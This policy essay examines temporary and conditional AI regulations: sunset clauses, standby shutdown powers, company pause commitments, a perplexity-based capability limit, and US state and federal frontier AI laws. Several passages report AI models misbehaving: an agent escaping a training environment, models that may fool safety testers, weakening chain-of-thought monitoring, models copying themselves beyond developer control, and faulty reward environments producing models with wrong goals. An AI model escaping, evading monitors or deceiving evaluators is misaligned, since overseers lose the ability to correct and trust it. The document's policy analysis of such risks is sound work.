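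In computer security, the evidence suggests that defenders have the advantage when they can repair their own systems quickly, as Mozilla did. Anthropic also reports that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of its public models, mostly because they were fixing their own code. But a hospital with old equipment may be unable to install a fix, while an attacker with the same model needs only one unpatched flaw.

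Fixes can also help attackers, because anyone can study a repair published by an open-source project to work out what was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which makes it less useful to keep a flaw's details secret until users have updated. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, and users then needed more time to install the updates. If an agent can build an attack in a day, those delays matter more than how many flaws a defender finds.

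A temporary limit on access to AI models is more useful in biology than in computer security. Keeping a hacking model from the public also keeps it from many of the people who would use it to fix software. Far fewer people need a model's help with dangerous viruses, and vetted laboratories could still have it. But the limit would achieve little unless governments used the extra months to improve DNA screening and buy masks.

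## Powers that expire or wait for a trigger

Officials rarely give up a useful power voluntarily, so a temporary restriction, such as a limit on access to dangerous models, stays temporary only if the rules end it. Three kinds of rules are common. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A standby power is in law from the start, but officials may use it only after a defined event. A conditional commitment takes the form "if a model can do X, we stop until Y is in place". Companies make these commitments voluntarily, but a legislature could require them.

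### Who decides that the condition is met

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so there is no dispute about when it expires. At renewal, legislators decide whether the power has been worth keeping. The audit rules in the draft Great American AI Act, for example, would expire after three years. Congress could also set an expiry date for a law that overrides state AI rules.

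The official who wants to use a standby power is often the one who declares that its triggering event has happened. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. If the trigger were "a threat to public safety", the state could find one almost whenever it liked, but a court could check the facts if the trigger were "a model has copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control". However, a precise trigger may exclude an emergency nobody imagined.

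A conditional commitment requires judging whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards against it are good enough. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, points out that such commitments depend on accurate tests of ability. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the commitment never requires the developer to stop.

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | Who judges the condition |
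|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power ends | Legislators, when they vote on renewal |
| Standby power | The power stays unused | Usually the official who would use it, sometimes with later review by a court |
| Company's conditional commitment | Development continues | The company |
| Conditional rule in law | Development continues until a test shows X, then stops until Y is in place | A regulator, auditor or court |

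A conditional rule in law comes closest to licensing, because whoever judges the safeguards also decides whether the developer may continue.

### Radical optionality

Governments could also prepare to regulate without yet deciding what to restrict. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. The published essay rests on four assumptions:

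- there is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that this will begin within ten years;
- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them;
- a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight;
- governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

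A preview of Winter and Bullock's essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument is stronger without it, because someone who doubts this can still accept the other four.

Many of their recommendations are familiar: publication of safety plans, audits, and protection for employees who report dangers. They also want developers to report more sensitive information privately to a federal agency. An abandoned Biden administration rule would have required this with little work, about five companies each sending one email every few months. Other recommendations would strengthen the government. CAISI would get a legal mandate and more money, agencies would set up secure ways to share information with one another and with allies, and a "reserve corps" of industry experts could advise officials in an emergency. The government would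 also write voluntary standards for securing model weights, and could make them a condition of federal contracts.

Winter and Bullock think almost any realistic measure of this kind is worth the money, because even a 5% chance of making such a large transition go better would justify a 95% chance that the money is wasted. That reasoning works for salaries and test equipment, but less well for a measure that might also help an abusive official, where the main risk is abuse of power rather than wasted money.

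They call this danger "giving the government a hammer", meaning that regulators with a new tool may start to imagine problems to use it on. They answer that most of the measures give agencies knowledge and staff rather than powers to forbid anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. In a shorter version for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a government that understands the technology can write a targeted rule instead of a crude one.

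This answer is convincing for hiring and testing. It is weaker for their proposal to let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, because the agency could extend the law to a company it disliked. They do make a good practical case for the proposal. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its highly capable R1. An agency could have responded faster than the legislature.

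Supervision by the White House also offers little protection against abuse by the White House. A reader's comment on Bullock's article raised a related problem. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, long an independent agency, at will. Congress would therefore struggle to create an independent federal body to decide when a standby power's trigger had been met.

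Partly for such reasons, Winter and Bullock do not recommend wider emergency powers. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of abuse, but admit that a government might need to act the same way quickly in a real emergency. Even without new powers, officials can repurpose existing laws. In June 2026, the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market using export controls that Congress had not written for that purpose. A narrow standby power with a clear trigger, a short time limit and a right of appeal might be safer than improvising with old laws, but only if it replaced those laws in an AI emergency. If Congress kept both, officials could choose whichever law restrained them least.

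### How company promises to pause have held

Companies have more experience with conditional commitments than governments do. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, found that several laboratories had since weakened their promises to pause.

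Competition is the main reason companies give for loosening their safety commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument for rules that apply to every developer. It also means that one company's promise is weakest under intense competition, when it matters most.

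OpenAI's Astra is the best test so far of a threshold that a company kept. In August, OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and paused some internal work. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Expert-led testing had produced working attacks on a browser and the core of an operating system, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

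OpenAI released Astra a few days later, about a month after the pause, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). The Japanese news site ITmedia NEWS reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026) that the released version allowed only defensive security work and that vetted defenders would get more advanced functions in stages. By September 8, OpenAI was rolling the model out to ordinary ChatGPT users, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026).

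The threshold led to a delay and to restrictions on a valuable product. But OpenAI itself decided when Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards were necessary and when they were good enough. It decided they were good enough while one important safeguard was getting worse. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's system card described a substantial decline in how well this worked for Astra.

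Within days of the release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, but that the company could rely less and less on monitoring its models' reasoning. He concluded that no laboratory had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. An outside judge might still have approved the release, but without one the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met its standard or interpreted it generously.

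The company paused again later that month, halting training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. It said this came at "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic has delayed its next training run until January, even though it dropped its earlier promise. So the companies acted more cautiously in late 2026 than their written promises required. But these pauses followed a series of embarrassing incidents, and each company can end its own pause whenever it likes. Pachocki wants to turn the companies' frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.

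### A shared limit measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that laboratories across the industry should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

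The proposal needs a common measure of ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

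perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later techniques mainly harness it. Perplexity is also a single number, so it leaves less room for argument than a judgment that a model is "dangerous".

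According to Constantin, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement. These are the hardest parts of such an agreement. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A limit that only a few leading companies accept avoids such a regime but leaves everyone else free to continue. Competitors that agree to hold back their products might also need an exemption from antitrust law.

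Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in the December essay that also disclosed how little computing most recent Claude models took. But he thinks a limit based on perplexity alone has three faults. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

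Developers could also cheat easily by training the model to predict the test text slightly worse without making it any less useful. Companies want high scores on most benchmarks and have to work for them, but here they would want a low score.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make models less capable but also harder to trust. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns in its response that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

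Comparing models from different companies is harder still because the companies divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose one model divides a page into 1,300 tokens and has a loss of 1.5 per token, while another divides it into 1,000 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.95 per token. Both have a total loss of 1,950, so they predict the page equally well, but their perplexities are about 4.5 and 7.0. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, though every company would still have to use the same secret test text.

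OpenAI's figures suggest that a limit on perplexity might leave much of AI progress unrestricted. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining score was barely better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If the industry had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would constrain the company more now.

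Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open-weight reasoning models to estimate the effect of holding perplexity fixed. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best models would otherwise gain 20 points in a year on a capability index, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about 10. A limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, and perhaps slow it less, since companies would move money and staff into whatever remained unrestricted. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

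Some supporters of a slowdown would still find half speed valuable. It would also avoid one problem with licensing, because smaller companies could keep catching up while the limit held the leaders back. But someone would still have to judge whether a laboratory's safeguards were good enough for it to exceed the limit.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to the danger, but they are harder to measure and leave more to judgement. One compromise would be to use perplexity only to trigger an automatic outside examination when a model crosses the threshold. A company that manipulated its perplexity score would still face the other tests.

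### The USA PATRIOT Act

Older laws give better evidence on whether temporary powers end. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire on December 31, 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent.

Congress kept expiry dates on the other two powers, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones, and on a related power from 2004. It then renewed all three repeatedly, sometimes for only two or three months at a time. Few legislators wanted to be blamed for weakening the police if an attack followed.

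The debates over these renewals also took place before the public knew that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed this in 2013. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

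After that, the expiry date helped limit the powers. They lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored them the next day in a law that banned the bulk collection of phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on changes, and Congress did not revive them. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before the lapse.

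The sunset clause therefore did little for more than a decade, then gave reformers leverage once the public knew what the government was doing. Keeping AI testing secret could cause the same delay. If Congress had to renew the testing arrangement under Executive Order 14409 without knowing how officials had used it, the vote would be close to a formality.

### Security rules for chemical plants

A sunset clause can also end a programme that almost everyone supports. In 2006, Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. The rules eventually covered about 3,200 sites, each of which had to write a security plan suited to its risks. The government inspected the sites and checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watchlist.

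The original authority lasted three years, and Congress extended it many times. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. The Senate tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected. He argued that Congress had not properly examined whether the programme worked or duplicated other rules. The Senate adjourned without an ordinary vote, and the programme expired on July 28.

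From that day, the government could not inspect a plant, check its employees' names or require it to keep its security plan. More than two years later, Congress had not restored the programme, even though the chemical industry's main trade group wanted it back. Some companies probably kept their security measures anyway, but inspectors could no longer find out which ones had not.

Paul's question was fair. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators ask whether a programme works, but this programme ended without an answer. A few years without a major attack would not show whether the rules worked, because such attacks are rare with or without them. Safety laws for catastrophic AI risk have the same weakness. When they work, nothing visible happens, so few people argue passionately for renewing them.

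### National emergencies

American emergency powers are a clear example of standby powers that became permanent. In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that they gave presidents access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a president to declare an emergency publicly and name the powers to be used. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

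By the middle of 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act, and about 50 were still in force. The oldest began in November 1979, during the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, which supports sanctions against the Iranian government.

The yearly expiry date fails because the president, who holds the power, can also renew it. Congress originally gave itself the right to end an emergency by a simple majority in both chambers. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot overrule the executive this way without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes. It voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.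 Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

The act does not define an emergency, so the president also decides when there is one. Courts have been more willing to examine what a power allows than whether an emergency exists. In 2025, Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits, which the country had run for decades, and imposed tariffs on most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026 because the statute he had used does not authorise them.

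### When temporary powers last and useful ones vanish

| | Who had to act to keep the power? | Who could end it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act surveillance powers | Congress and the president | Either, by failing to agree | 14 of 16 became permanent; the rest lapsed in 2020 |
| Chemical-plant rules | Congress and the president | In practice, one senator and a full calendar | Lapsed by accident in 2023 |
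| National emergencies | The president alone | The president, or two-thirds of Congress | About half remain in force |

A temporary power tends to become permanent when its holder can renew it alone, when secrecy hides how officials have used it, or when legislators expect blame for ending it. These conditions do not depend on whether the power is useful. A useful programme is most likely to lapse when its benefits are invisible, no powerful agency defends it, and one opponent can delay the vote past the deadline.

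More frequent votes reduce one danger but make an accidental lapse more likely. Suppose Congress has a 5% chance of missing each deadline by accident. A programme renewed every two years would have about a 23% chance of an accidental lapse within ten years (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with about 10% for one renewed every five years (1 − 0.95²).

Legislators can therefore match the expiry date to what the power does. A power to stop a company from training or releasing a model can do great damage if misused, so it should end quickly unless the legislature votes to keep it. Bills in Congress would apply this rule to national emergencies, ending them after 30 days unless both chambers approved them. A duty to report incidents restricts a company much less, and a lapse would leave a permanent gap in the evidence. The duty could last five years or more, with one automatic extension of a few months if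 the legislature missed the deadline.

Anthropic's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be the most coercive of these measures while it lasted. Congress could write the length into the law, require a public report on what developers and testers had learned, and allow an extension only by a separate vote. If the vote failed or never happened, companies could resume. Supporters of a longer pause would dislike that default, because a single senator might be able to end the wait by delaying the vote. Congress could guarantee a vote before the deadline, as it does for some trade agreements and military base closures, so that the wait would end only if a majority refused to extend it.

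## What legislatures have passed, weakened and blocked

Legislatures would have to adopt most of the improvements suggested so far. Their decisions since 2024 are good evidence of what is politically possible, but weaker evidence of what works, since some provisions passed easily only because companies were already doing what those provisions required.

### The defeat of SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hire an auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Companies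 that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

This went well beyond European law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Elon Musk and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to the state. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

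Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That was a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places its main duties on even fewer companies. SB 53 differed mainly in requiring less of the companies it covered.

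### What California, New York and Illinois kept

Wiener also wrote SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Encode co-sponsored it. OpenAI lobbied against it, and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Legislators added an audit requirement to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote in September.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was similarly weakened. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text from California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill, helped fund a political committee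 that made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, includes the annual audits that California and New York had dropped. Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, praised it as a landmark. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has objected to similar audits in a federal draft because it considers them a threat to trade secrets.

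| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Incident reports | Yes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Narrowed | Dropped; a general state law applies | Kept |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Added, then dropped | Dropped | Restored, from 2028 |
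| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped | Not included | Not included |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | Dropped | Dropped from the final text | Not included |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | Dropped | Not included | Not included |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

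Legislators mostly kept duties that match what leading developers were already doing. All nine sets of rules that CSIS compared call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. The provisions that failed would have let the state prevent a release or made a violation expensive. For a model trained with $500 million of compute, the fine for a first violation under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million, fifty times SB 53's maximum.

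Bargaining also broadened some provisions. Drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, but the final laws lowered the threshold to more than 50. SB 53 also added loss of control to the list of dangers, and the other two states copied this addition. Companies had little reason to resist a wider definition because it mainly added to what they had to write about.

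CSIS points out that the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups helped shape nearly all of these laws, and that legislators in different states coordinated their bills. The laws' shared provisions therefore show what this group could agree on, and don't mean that each legislature reached the same conclusion independently.

### The White House against state laws

While states were passing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to preempt them with federal law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill. That December, Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

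President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration still needed courts to strike them down or Congress to override them. In March 2026, it sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

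Political pressure from the White House can help defeat a state bill without a federal law. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the senate, so the White House's opposition evidently mattered less to the voters who chose him than to the senators.

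### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, federal law would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits twice a year. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year.

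Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes a document from Trahan's office that says the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, a rule that has little to do with catastrophes.

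Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum. The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little in exchange for the states' powers. NetChoice broadly supported the effort despite its complaint about audits. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan within a week.

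Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone has proposed, but thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

He likes it mainly because federal agencies could write detailed rules. Under SB 53, xAI can comply with a short, general framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could set a minimum quality for frameworks, and CAISI could license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. Illinois's law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to write such rules for auditors. The draft would also begin building the federal expertise that Bullock called for in *Radical Optionality*.

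He finds two faults in the draft that Trahan's office has signalled it may fix. The draft does not protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and it does not make clear what happens to a developer that hires an auditor and then ignores the findings.

He mainly objects to the scope of the preemption. "Development" includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Courts would probably judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state law about how chatbots treat children might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. A Texas ban on developing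 AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

Bullock worries even more that the draft would block future state laws. He expects states to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous. He would accept a narrower exchange, with Congress replacing the states' rules on transparency, incidents and audits with better federal ones and leaving everything else alone.

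His conclusion depends on how much stronger those future state laws would be. States have been willing to act, but apart from Illinois's audits they have mostly copied one another's mild provisions. If that continued, relatively little would be lost in a three-year freeze, and the federal rules might justify it.

The freeze might also last longer than three years. In 1998, Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The draft makes this somewhat less likely for AI because CAISI's authority would also end after three years. Congress would therefore have to review the federal side of the bargain at about the same time.

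### One national rule or fifty

One large state's rule can affect customers everywhere, so supporters of preemption argue that people in Ohio should not have to live under rules that only Californian voters can change. Companies also fear following fifty sets of definitions and deadlines. The federal government has the weapons experts and classified information that states lack.

Their opponents answer that only state legislatures have acted in the United States. Knapp (2026) argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that the feared patchwork has not appeared because states are converging on a common standard. More than 250 state legislators have opposed federal efforts to override their laws. Knapp supports a federal framework but thinks Congress should stop letting the argument over preemption delay it.

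The evidence so far favours Knapp on frontier safety. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all three states' usual deadlines. Fifty laws would become a real problem if they conflicted, for example if one state required a developer to publish test results that another required it to keep secret. The evidence favours Knapp less on AI regulation in general, where states have passed very different laws on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes.

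Neither federal nor state regulation clearly concentrates less power than the other. A single federal rule would give more control to whichever administration was in office, including one that had already blacklisted a developer. State laws divide that control but increase the number of officials who can sue. The June draft would set one standard and have many attorneys general enforce it. That would make it harder for a president to ignore violations by a favoured company, but an unpopular company could still face fifty separate lawsuits.

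### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The sponsors put the draft's rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill would require model reports, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A spending test would avoid some of the problems with California's compute threshold.

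The sponsors say the bill would set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules. That would require Congress to override at least the state laws on the same subjects, so the argument over preemption applies to the shorter bill too.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. By early December, neither the bill nor the larger draft had become law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

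Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will control the committees and decide which bills get a vote. Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and a law clarifying when companies are liable for what their AI systems do, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, wants to chair the House Science Committee and write "responsible regulations". Senator Chris Van Hollen campaigned for majority leader partly on mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026).

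President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence bill, though Republicans tried this with preemption in 2025 and failed.

### Delay in Europe and a promise in Paris

The European Union passed the AI Act, a much broader law than any American state has passed, and has since postponed part of it. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment delays duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August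 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, effective December 2, 2026. It did not postpone the duties of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August as planned. The delay is a reason to doubt that governments will hold firmly to costly rules, but it does not weaken Europe's main protection against catastrophic risk.

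The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, is not binding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies have already weakened more specific promises they made in Seoul in 2024, so the Paris Call is unlikely to restrain a developer that wants to move faster.

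### Whether incidents changed the bargaining

Frightening events have changed what politicians propose more than what they pass. Trahan wrote that she came to support the June draft because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement after Anthropic's announcement but before the Hugging Face break-in in July, so the break-in cannot explain why audits survived there.

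After the break-in, some provisions that legislators had dropped regained support. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June, found that compulsory shutdown powers had lost support everywhere, but by November Newsom's administration was recommending such a power. Independent evaluation, which legislators removed from SB 53 before passing it, is now a priority for the party that will run Congress, as is developer liability.

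Senators also paid more attention to how the federal government handled new models. In August, five Democrats questioned the administration's "unpredictable oversight" and unclear standards (Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Senator Ruben Gallego requested a Senate committee devoted to AI (Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

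By early December, neither Congress nor California had passed a stronger frontier safety law in response, partly because of timing. OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in on August 26, five days before California's legislature finished its session. Newsom leaves office in January, so a new governor will decide whether to sign the kind of bill he vetoed in 2024.

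## Whether limited measures are enough

None of the three state laws on frontier AI lets an official stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The laws rely on the company, its customers, the courts or a later legislature to act on what the company discloses. People who expect a catastrophe soon doubt that anyone would act in time.

### The case for hard limits

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues for an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until developers can prove it safe. He also supports weaker laws such as SB 53 but expects them to prevent little harm by themselves. He thinks safety tests have only a small chance of catching the worst danger, because an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its testers. Requiring developers to publish safety frameworks changes little, because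 most already do so and drop the inconvenient parts. Incident reporting depends on luck, since the first serious incident might go unnoticed or come too late.

Nobody can recall an engineered virus, or an AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers, the way a carmaker can recall a model with faulty brakes. If the first serious failure is of that kind, a government that planned to learn from failures will not get a chance to apply what it learned.

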